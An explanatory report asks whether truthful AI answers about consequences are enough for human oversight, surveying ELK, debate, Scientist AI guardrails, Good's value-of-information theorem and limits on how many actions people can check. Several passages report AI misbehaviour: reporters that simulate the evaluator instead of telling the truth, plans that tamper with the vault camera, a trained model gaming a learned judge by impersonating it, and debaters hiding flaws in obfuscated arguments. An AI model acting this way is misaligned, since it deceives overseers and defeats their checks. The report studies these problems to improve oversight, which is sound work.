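# Whether truthful answers about consequences are enough for humans to get what they want from AI

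## What it means for an AI to answer truthfully about consequences

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want. A recurring idea in the field is that an AI should tell people what its actions will lead to, so that they can choose the actions whose results they like. The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgments decide which actions an AI takes, or which ones earn a reward in training. A *truthful answer* matches what the AI itself believes and responds to a question the overseer understands. The *sufficiency claim* is that reliable truthful answers about consequences are enough for overseers to get what they want. Two lines of research rely on something like this claim. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot observe. Debate is a training method in which two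 AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. Both respond to a weakness in the usual way of training AI on human judgments.

### Training on human judgments

In the ordinary method, people rate what a system did, or choose the better of two things it might do. Rating takes a lot of human time, so developers often train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first system until its behaviour scores well. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) rank the tasks this method might be used for by difficulty. The easiest are tasks people can do themselves, such as labelling a picture, where the system only has to imitate them. Harder tasks are ones a person could not perform but can judge on sight, such as steering an oddly built robot through a backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find, and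 then the rating records only that the judge liked the answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard illustration. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate the predicted footage, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the AI searches through many action sequences for one whose footage will rate well. People can rate the footage by looking at whether the diamond is there, without following the actions, which may be far too intricate to understand.

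People rate the AI's action sequences by looking at camera footage. Some sequences that produce good footage keep thieves out, while others swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false image, and they all get the same rating. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a cruder example, in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The observer sees a safe diamond and approves, which nudges the AI toward helping thieves with the tape. The AI is doing what its training rewards, rather than being outwitted. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help for a while, but they do not want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than their own AI finds ways around them.

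The predictor still offers a way to learn what happened, because it had to predict the footage accurately. If a plan ends with a doctored camera feed, the model can forecast that feed only by somehow representing the doctoring. This is roughly the sense in which it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they give three signs of it: the fact is plainly part of the world, the model can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation tracks the fact and thereby improves its predictions.

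People could ask the AI, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Anyone can understand that question, and a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody ever learned how the tampering worked. ELK is the problem of getting a good answer. A solution would be a way of training a model that takes about as many resources as the original, performs about as well, and never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues consider only *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. They suspect that this might suffice even in the long run if people leave the hard questions to their future selves.

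### Translating and guessing

Developers would attach a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. They can train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully about scenes where nobody is sure.

Two different reporters would pass that training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that hold the diamond and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. The two give identical answers on the easy scenes, because people watching those scenes believe what actually happened. On a scene with undetectable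 tampering, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes", so the simulator leaves the overseer no better off than the camera alone would.

Both reporters score perfectly on the easy scenes, so training cannot use their scores to choose between them. Mistaken labels make this worse, because the simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores higher. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a language model asked what happens when someone breaks a mirror. Developers reward "nothing happens", punish "seven years of bad luck", and do the same for a long list of similar questions. If they get a single label wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits every label, while "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

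Better labels catch some faulty reporters but not all of them. Suppose a skilled person operates the vault, tries to trick the observers, and labels the outcome using their knowledge of the trick. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer will then fail. But a reporter that copies the best-informed human imaginable, checking for every trick a person could think of, will still pass, even though it would miss a trick that exploits physics no human knows. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

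Debate tries to address the same weakness by helping the judge. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One side's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's falsehoods. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that after training, developers can skip the argument and use the opening answer. A system that acts in the world would need one debate per action. Debate is appealing largely because a short exchange can stand in for an enormous tree of arguments, so a judge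 can assess more with limited effort. Christiano and colleagues think the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would remain in the worst case even if debate worked as hoped, since a model might acquire knowledge that no feasible amount of argument could make understandable to humans.

### True, believed, and informative

A statement can be true, it can match what the speaker believes, and it can leave the listener with an accurate understanding. People often use "honesty" to mean any of the three, but a statement can have one of these properties and lack another.

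Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, pull truth and belief apart with a football referee who has to rule on an offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. This time they are wrong, and the referee repeats their call. The call is false, yet the referee believed it. To state the difference exactly, let *Y* be the fact in question and *x* what the AI observes. The answer *y* is true if *Y* = *y* in the world. It matches the AI's belief if, by the AI's own model of the world, no other value *y′* is more probable:

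P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | *x*) for every *y′*.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer "truthful" if it is true and "honest" if the AI believes it. In the claim that truthful answers are enough, "truthful" means what they call "honest", so a truthful answer is the AI's best guess, whether or not it is right. The difference shrinks for very capable systems. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if an AI's observations are enough to determine a fact, a capable enough AI's best guess about it is correct.

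This standard of truthfulness doesn't consider what the listener will conclude. An AI that puts the chance of sunshine at 0.6, with rain and fog at 0.2 each, gives its best guess when it answers "the sun is shining", but a person who hears only that may plan a day with far too much confidence. Similarly, if an overseer asks the SmartVault what the camera shows, the AI can truthfully answer "a diamond on a pedestal", and the overseer goes home thinking the diamond is safe, which the image alone doesn't establish. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over whether a holiday should be in Alaska or Bali. The judge leans toward Bali until the first debater says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. This is true of the ordinary service, but it wrongly sends the judge back to Alaska until the rival mentions that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A reporter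 that answers only the question it is asked has no rival to supply the missing fact.

Anyone who claims that truthful answers are enough must therefore also show that those answers give overseers a good enough picture to choose by. Assuming this would beg the question. The rest of this report assumes only that the AI always answers truthfully and is capable enough that its beliefs are mostly right, and asks whether people would then get what they want. Research on ELK mostly leaves this question alone. Christiano and colleagues, for example, list "the complexity or incoherence of human values" among the problems they are not engaging with.

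### How far the assumption is from being met

Assuming that an AI is honest is generous, as a 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues shows. Its main theorem concerns developers who reward answers according to an evaluator's best guess at the truth. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere, and for all the developers know, training might produce any system that performs optimally in training. Under those conditions, it may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answers the evaluator would give. This is the ELK report's human simulator with any grading mechanism in the human's place. In the training situations, a goal of stating the truth and a goal of matching the evaluator call for the same behaviour, so the feedback cannot favour either. For example, an AI that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's flawless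 labels may have learned to spot faults or to predict the engineer, and nobody finds out which until it meets a fault too subtle for the engineer to see.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty only for training that judges a system by its behaviour and has no known bias toward honest systems. It doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that inspect a model's internals. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the AI can learn, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. This result seems more worrying in practice, because human raters do make patterned mistakes.

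Other researchers have tried to do without human labels on hard questions. Some methods train a model on easy questions with known answers and rely on it to answer hard ones truthfully too. Others use no labels and search a model's internal activity for whatever separates statements from their contradictions. Both kinds of method had done well on standard tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that those tests were too easy. They tried the methods under three harder conditions, and none did reliably well under any of them.

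*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a test in which each maths problem had a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt noted that some character agreed with one of the two, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, whereas most lost less than five when the distraction was stray punctuation. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. Another test imitated the search for rare misconduct, with training examples that were almost all safe computer commands. Only the method trained on separate easy questions scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands over malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only with the larger of two models. The last test mixed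 maths with political value claims that have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the politics as on the maths, and one of them classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

The tests used versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, answering without step-by-step reasoning, and left out methods that retrain the whole model. Stronger systems might well do better, but checking the methods would still be difficult because people want them for questions whose answers they don't know. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could keep failing on such questions without anyone noticing.

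Debate has fared somewhat better, at least with people as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on little-known developments in science and technology, with copies of one AI model arguing both sides. Judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after, so they were still wrong more than two times in five. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Weaker AI models were less dependable judges than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Because the debaters were assigned their sides and were not trained, the experiment tests whether debate helps a judge and provides little evidence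 about whether it makes an AI truthful. Carro and colleagues cite mixed results on training from the same year. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward gaming, and Wells and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in mathematics but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

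## The argument that truthful answers are enough

Suppose an AI gives its real best guess in reply to any question a person understands. The argument is that people would then get what they want, because they know which results they like and often only need the AI to tell them which plan will bring those results about. Once the AI says what it expects from each plan, people can compare the plans and take the one they prefer. Nobody has to write human values into code, and the AI doesn't have to hold those values itself.

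In the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, Paul Christiano explained roughly what a solution would be for. The Alignment Research Center hopes to train AI systems only on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If overseers knew everything the model knew, this would be ordinary training on human ratings. Where the model knows more, ELK would reveal the key information, so that overseers could understand an action's consequences and decide whether they think them good. In the SmartVault, people would still rate plans for guarding the diamond, but they would know which plans involve tampering with the camera. Training on these ratings should teach the system to propose plans that look good to people who know the facts.

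Overseers could also ask the AI about their own reactions, such as "Would I regret approving this if I saw how it turned out?" This question is partly about the overseer, and a capable AI may have a good idea of the answer. Questions like this go beyond narrow elicitation. According to another reply in the same thread, more ambitious forms of ELK do more of the work of getting good human feedback, until good outcomes need only a "very simple wrapper" around ELK, such as training on approval.

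### Choosing through debate

In a debate, the overseer acts as judge and doesn't have to think of the questions. Irving and colleagues give the example of two AIs debating where to go on holiday, such as Alaska or Bali. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, two opening answers are enough to find the best one in the world. If the first debater names anything less than the best, the second can win by naming a better one, so the first has to open with the best. The judge only has to compare two destinations, without seeing a list of them all.

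Real judges might rank two answers wrongly because they have forgotten about passports, so the debaters then supply facts. The debate ends when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. A debater who began with Alaska can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because by then Bali has already beaten Alaska.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) uses the same holiday example with a different line of argument. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, and the debater for Bali replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the second wins by pointing out that it is January. The debaters could also have argued about jet lag, the cost of the flight, or a business call at an awkward hour. The judge follows only one line of argument, on the assumption that a strong debater would have chosen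 another if it had offered a better chance of winning. The debate includes facts about both the world and the traveller, but the traveller's preferences decide the matter throughout.

### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal uses an honest predictor to check the actions of other AI systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. If companies build powerful AI agents anyway, which plan and act, a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that the guardrail would reject any action it predicts is likely to cause harm.

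In the 2025 design, the Scientist AI first works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, since a rule like "do not endanger the public" could mean several things. It then estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of those readings. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the action doesn't go ahead. In Christiano's account, people judge the consequences of particular plans. In the 2025 design, they make most of their judgments in advance, by stating what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept, and the guardrail applies those judgments to every action. This saves a great deal of human time, but no person looks at most of the decisions.

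LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build such systems, has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describes its current design, which centers on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Developers label most of the training text as "someone claimed X" and leave the predictor to infer whether X is true. They also never reward a prediction for what happens after people hear it, so that training does not favor predictions that steer events. Returning a probability also avoids the false confidence that a best guess alone can give.

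LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example. A user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause something its designers have marked as harmful. The estimate is 30%, far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user gets only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

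The system also estimates how likely the same harm would be if it released nothing. Bengio and colleagues compare the two chances in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If the harm had a 1% chance anyway, an answer that raises it to 30% multiplies the odds by about 42. If the harm already had a 28% chance, a rise to 30% multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the answer might pass. The guardrail counts only the risk an answer adds, so it protects people well only if they would be reasonably safe without the answer.

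The 2026 safety argument covers the danger that the predictor develops hidden aims. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, people's misuse of honest predictions, or whether the data are good enough to reveal every hazard. LawZero says that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but the predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle, so people still have to supply the values.

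### Why free information never hurts an ideal chooser

ELK, debate and Scientist AI all assume that people choose better when they know more. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that this holds for an ideal chooser, in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse, who could work out its chance of winning from the jockey alone or from everything known about the race. He asked why the better-informed figure is a better guide, given that each is correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

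Good compared the two ways of choosing by their *expected utility*, the average of how much a person values each possible result, weighted by its probability. Suppose an overseer has to pick one of two plans. Plan A is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Plan B is worth 1 for certain. With no further information, plan A has an expected utility of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

so the overseer takes plan B and gets 1. Now an AI that knows how plan A would turn out answers truthfully before the choice. With probability 0.6 the answer is "well", and the overseer takes plan A and gets 10. Otherwise the overseer takes plan B and gets 1. Before hearing the answer, the overseer can therefore expect

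0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4.

The answer is worth 5.4 because it lets the overseer use plan A only when plan A works, even though the answer improves neither plan.

The general proof has the same structure. Write EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of plan *a* after answer *e*, and P(*e*) for the probability of getting that answer. Someone who chooses without asking must settle on one plan for every case, and can expect at most

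max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*), summing over the possible answers *e*.

Someone who asks can pick the best plan for each answer, and expects

Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)].

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because anyone who asks can still choose the same plan every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. It does at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each American state as by picking one regime for the whole country. The two quantities are equal when some plan is best whatever the answer. If plan A's bad result were worth 2 instead of −20, the overseer would take plan A either way, and the answer would be worth nothing.

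The AI doesn't have to be infallible. If it is right 90% of the time, both when plan A would turn out well and when it would turn out badly, the overseer can still expect about 5. But overseers need a fair idea of how reliable it is. If its accuracy fell below about 61%, an overseer who obeyed every answer would do worse than one who always took plan B. Good's ideal chooser would know the accuracy and ignore the answers in that case. Even for this chooser, the theorem guarantees a gain only on average, and Ahmed and Salow note that a particular tip can still mislead.

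The proof makes assumptions that can fail in real cases. The information has to be free, meaning that getting it takes no money or time and loses no opportunity. In the example, if waiting for the answer did more than 5.4 worth of damage, the overseer should take plan B at once. Learning the answer also must not make the plans worse. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but only while they don't know who the villain is. That person has reason to refuse a free plot summary.

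Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, which arises when people can't tell exactly what they have learned. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance is accurate only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so "even" now looks twice as likely as "odd". The observer therefore pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses because 53 is odd. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes the wrong answer look likelier, so the observer would do better not to look. This account of what a glance teaches is controversial. In any case, a plain "no, the diamond is gone" carries little of this risk, though the vague impression left by a long technical explanation might carry more.

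### From an ideal chooser to a human one

Good's chooser has a list of plans and can carry out any of them. It weighs every answer instantly, responds to facts and not to phrasing, and has fixed values that attach to results. The theorem takes all of this for granted, and it covers only the questions that someone actually asks. To apply it to human overseers, a defender of the sufficiency claim needs six premises:

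1. People can act on their verdict, which means that a good plan is available and that they have the power to choose it and stop the others.
2. They can judge enough cases in the time they have (see "How much humans can ask and judge").
3. Their questions reach every fact that matters to the choice (see "Facts that nobody thinks to ask about").
4. The wording of a true answer doesn't change what they choose (see "True answers that steer a choice by their wording or selection").
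5. Once they are informed, their preferences settle which plan they want (see "Whether full information settles what a person wants").
6. A description of consequences can capture everything they care about (see "Preferences about how results come about").

### Options, power and disagreement

The premise that people can act on their verdict fails in several ordinary ways. Truthful answers help an overseer choose from a list of plans, but the list may contain no good ones. Suppose plan C would be worth 8 for certain, but nobody has proposed it. An overseer with truthful answers about plans A and B can expect 6.4, less than the 8 they would get with no answers but with plan C on the list.

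A veto helps least when doing nothing is also bad. If thieves are on their way to the SmartVault and every proposed plan ends with a doctored camera, an overseer who rejects them all still loses the diamond. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right. It argues that inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, because people can put off a decision that might be catastrophic and gather more data while the world stays much as it would be without powerful AI. This seems right for a decision about whether to launch something new, but it is less convincing once other powerful systems are already at work. Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest in the 2025 paper that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one, and a guardrail that only blocks actions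 can't provide that defence.

ELK and debate do better on this point. In Christiano's account, informed ratings train the system that proposes the plans, so its proposals should improve. In a debate, each side gains by naming a better option than its rival does. Both methods are still limited to options the AI can find, so if none of those gives people what they want, truthful answers won't be enough.

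An overseer may also learn the truth and be unable to act on it. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI systems that pick incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results could prove very effective. People would then have strong incentives to build them, and someone might deploy them despite the risks and other people's best efforts to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues warn that hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and they accept that regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but not remove it. An honest guardrail protects against an agent only if whoever runs the agent installs it and leaves it on.

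Sometimes everyone involved is well informed and the result is still bad. Imagine two companies that must each decide whether to deploy a risky system or wait. If both wait, each gets 3. If both deploy, each gets 1. If only one deploys, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Truthful AIs have explained these payoffs to both companies. Each does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both deploy and get 1. Neither has misjudged the consequences of its choice. They need an enforceable agreement to wait, and knowing the payoffs doesn't create one, though honest AI might make it easier to monitor.

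Then there is the question of who the overseer is. A group of people can agree on every fact and still want different things. Suppose three friends use a debate to plan a holiday together, and they rank the destinations as follows:

| Friend | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |
| Ben | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
| Cleo | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |

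Two of the three prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Alaska. If they judge by majority vote, the second debater can always name a destination that beats the first debater's choice. The two-answer method finds the best destination for one traveller, but it fails here because the group has no overall favourite. More facts about the destinations won't help unless they change someone's preferences.

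Truthful answers can prevent an agreement that people would gladly have made. Two neighbours know that one of their houses will flood this year, but not which one. Both would happily promise to share the loss. If an AI then tells them whose house it will be, the lucky neighbour no longer has a selfish reason to agree. Both might have preferred, in advance, that nobody ask. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single chooser whose options don't depend on what other people learn.

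*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that individuals and cultures will still disagree about which actions are good even after ideal reflection. It proposes that the AI either choose something reasonable on either view or hand the question back to people for more discussion. Handing it back makes sense when delay does little harm, though it favours people who prefer the status quo. The guardrail in the 2025 Scientist AI design is similarly cautious. It can block an action that breaks any plausible reading of a rule, so it may block more actions as the number of disputed readings grows.

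Truthful answers may still be useful despite these failures, and a defender could fairly reply that informing people was never meant to give them power or make them agree. But this reply limits the claim that truthful answers are enough to choices among available plans, where an overseer, or a group with an accepted way of deciding, controls the choice.

### Three strengths of the claim

How much a failed premise matters depends on what "getting what they want" means. On a modest reading, it means using truthful answers to avoid catastrophe. For that, overseers need to recognise a disaster when the AI describes one, and they need a safe alternative. Most people can reject a plan that would kill millions without examining their values closely. The Scientist AI guardrail aims mainly to prevent catastrophe. An overseer could even avoid catastrophe by refusing every plan, as long as nothing else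 caused one, but would then gain nothing from the AI.

Someone might claim instead that truthful answers let overseers choose better than they do now. Good's theorem supports this claim most directly, and the answers don't have to cover everything. Learning one relevant fact took the overseer in the example from 1 to 6.4. But overseers who choose better on average can still approve a catastrophic plan. If each approved plan carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that none of the answers revealed, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand plans is about 63%.

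The strongest claim is that truthful answers get people what they would want on reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes this as the answer someone would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help noticing their own biases. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*, and the paper leaves open whether it is well defined for actual humans. Good's theorem can't establish this claim, because it measures success by the chooser's current values. If an overseer would give up those values after more thought, truthful answers may just make them more efficient at getting things they wouldn't want on reflection.

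All six premises matter for this last claim, but a person can avoid a catastrophe even with confused preferences about holidays. Christiano's stated hope is closer to the modest end of this range. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, he writes that he would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to figure out what they want, while keeping their options open. He wants people to decide when and how AI takes part in that process, without having to rush into it to stay competitive.

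## How much humans can ask and judge

Unlike Good's ideal chooser, human overseers have a limited *evaluation bandwidth*, the number and difficulty of the judgments they can make in the time they have. A truthful answer makes no difference if nobody has time to ask for it, read it and weigh it. If an AI acts much faster than people can judge, nobody will compare the consequences of most of its actions with what people want, even if it would have answered honestly.

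### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, and an overseer needs two minutes to ask about each one, read the answer and decide. Judging every action would take about 33,000 hours a day, a full day's work for more than 4,000 people.

Checking a random sample costs less but tends to miss rare failures. If one action in 10,000 does serious harm, the chance that *n* random checks find no harmful action is 0.9999 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, overseers need to bring this below 0.05:

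*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

Overseers need about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 actions. At two minutes each, those checks take 1,000 hours. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million. These figures assume that overseers recognise every failure they look at. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many checks. If they wrongly object to 1% of harmless actions, 30,000 checks will produce about 300 false alarms alongside about three real failures, and somebody has to tell them apart.

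Checking a sample of actions can also reveal failures without preventing them. At this rate, the system takes about 100 harmful actions a day, and 30,000 checks cover only 3% of what it does, so each harmful action has a 97% chance of going unchecked. If the harm is reversible, overseers can use the few failures they find to correct the system and repair the damage from the rest. But if one of the hundred actions causes an irreversible disaster, it will probably have happened before anyone checks.

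Checking a sample of answers is enough when each mistake does little harm. Suppose a system answers routine customer questions, each mistake costs $10, and 30,000 checks find no mistakes. Overseers can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, so they should expect to lose less than about $1,000 a day on a million answers. Most businesses could accept that loss. But if one mistake could cause a catastrophe, the same result would offer little reassurance, because the system could still be making nearly 100 mistakes a day. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), which concerns how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, calls it imperative to prevent "rare, catastrophic actions" by superhuman AI.

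### Fixed rules and learned judges

If an AI answers truthfully, overseers can save some time by having a program ask the same question about every action, such as "Will this kill anyone?", and block the action if the answer is yes. The Scientist AI guardrail works in a similar way. This method suits harms that people can describe in advance and would never accept, but it handles trade-offs badly. A rule against any action that raises anyone's chance of dying would block most roads and many medicines, so someone has to decide case by case how much risk the benefits justify.

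Overseers could also ask the AI to rank the day's actions by how likely people are to object to them, then spend their 1,000 hours reviewing the top 30,000. If the AI is honest, this should find far more problems than a random sample would. It still depends on asking for the right ranking and on people recognising the problems.

Developers can use a learned model of human ratings for cases that need judgment, as they do in ordinary training. Irving and colleagues propose this for debate. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the learned judge could be less capable than the debaters and need less training data. Developers could test the learned judge by showing the same debates to it and to a person and comparing their verdicts.

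That test measures whether the model agrees with the person, who may be wrong. Random slips tend to cancel out over a large sample, but consistent mistakes do not. If people misjudge 2% of cases in a predictable way, a perfect copy of their judgment will get 20,000 of the million daily actions wrong. Rare failures are also hard to learn, since 30,000 verdicts on random actions include only about three examples of a one-in-10,000 failure. Asking an honest AI to predict the overseer's verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because accurate predictions reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Overseers could ask the AI to predict what they would decide after a month of thought, but then the AI would be doing most of the evaluating.

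The errors matter more once developers train another system to maximise the learned judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model's approval as the reward. The judge's approval kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge in about 90% of its answers. A truthful system wouldn't use impersonation, the crudest of these tricks. But training would still favour any plan that the judge overrates, even if every answer about the plan were true.

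### How a short debate can settle a long question

Debate addresses a different part of the problem, the difficulty of each judgment. In the holiday example, two opening answers replaced a list of every destination. Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that returns yes or no. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

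On its own, the judge can settle only questions that it can work out directly. If an AI may show it a piece of evidence *x*, it can settle questions of the form

"is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = yes?"

The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which a judge can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. For example, an AI can prove that a huge number isn't prime by showing two smaller factors, and the judge only has to multiply them. Ordinary training on human ratings is similar, because the AI searches for a good result and people only need to recognise it.

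Now a second AI may reply with *y*. The first AI wins if it can find an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes for every possible *y*, meaning that its claim survives every objection. With more turns, the first AI needs an opening move such that, for every reply, it has an answer to that reply, and so on. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it includes much more.

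Counting primes shows how debate can reduce the judge's work. Suppose an AI called Alice says how many primes there are below a billion. To defend her total, she also says how many there are below 500 million. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She splits that half in two, and they continue. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done only some subtraction and one test, without looking at the other numbers. The judge can rely on Bob's choices instead of checking everything, because a strong opponent would have chosen a half that Alice had miscounted.

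Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. In a debate, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation made of *m* simple operations on single bits, the judge reads at most about log₂ *m* + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

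These results assume that the judge, *H*, settles the last small question correctly every time, since a debater who knows where *H* goes wrong can steer the argument there. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the usual assumption explicit by modelling human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives one fixed answer to each question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debate protocol in which the answers can vary at random. The judge asks the same question many times and averages the answers, which removes random variation but not consistent bias.

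Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate, and they leave open whether people are above it. If people are not, they suggest taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight, or teaching people to judge. Each of these takes more human time.

Debate also doesn't reduce the number of actions that people have to judge. In an experiment reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people took about 11 minutes to judge each case. At that rate, a million debates would take about 183,000 hours. Anyone using debate at this scale would still have to rely on sampling or a learned judge for most cases, with their weaknesses.

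### Arguments too long to search

The argument from PSPACE also assumes that Bob can find Alice's mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran debates among people, many about physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* that debaters in Bob's position often couldn't. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal flaw without either side knowing where the flaw was. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

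Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim in two: there are no prime factors below some number *X*, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure. In the physics debates, though, the bad arguments looked much like good ones.

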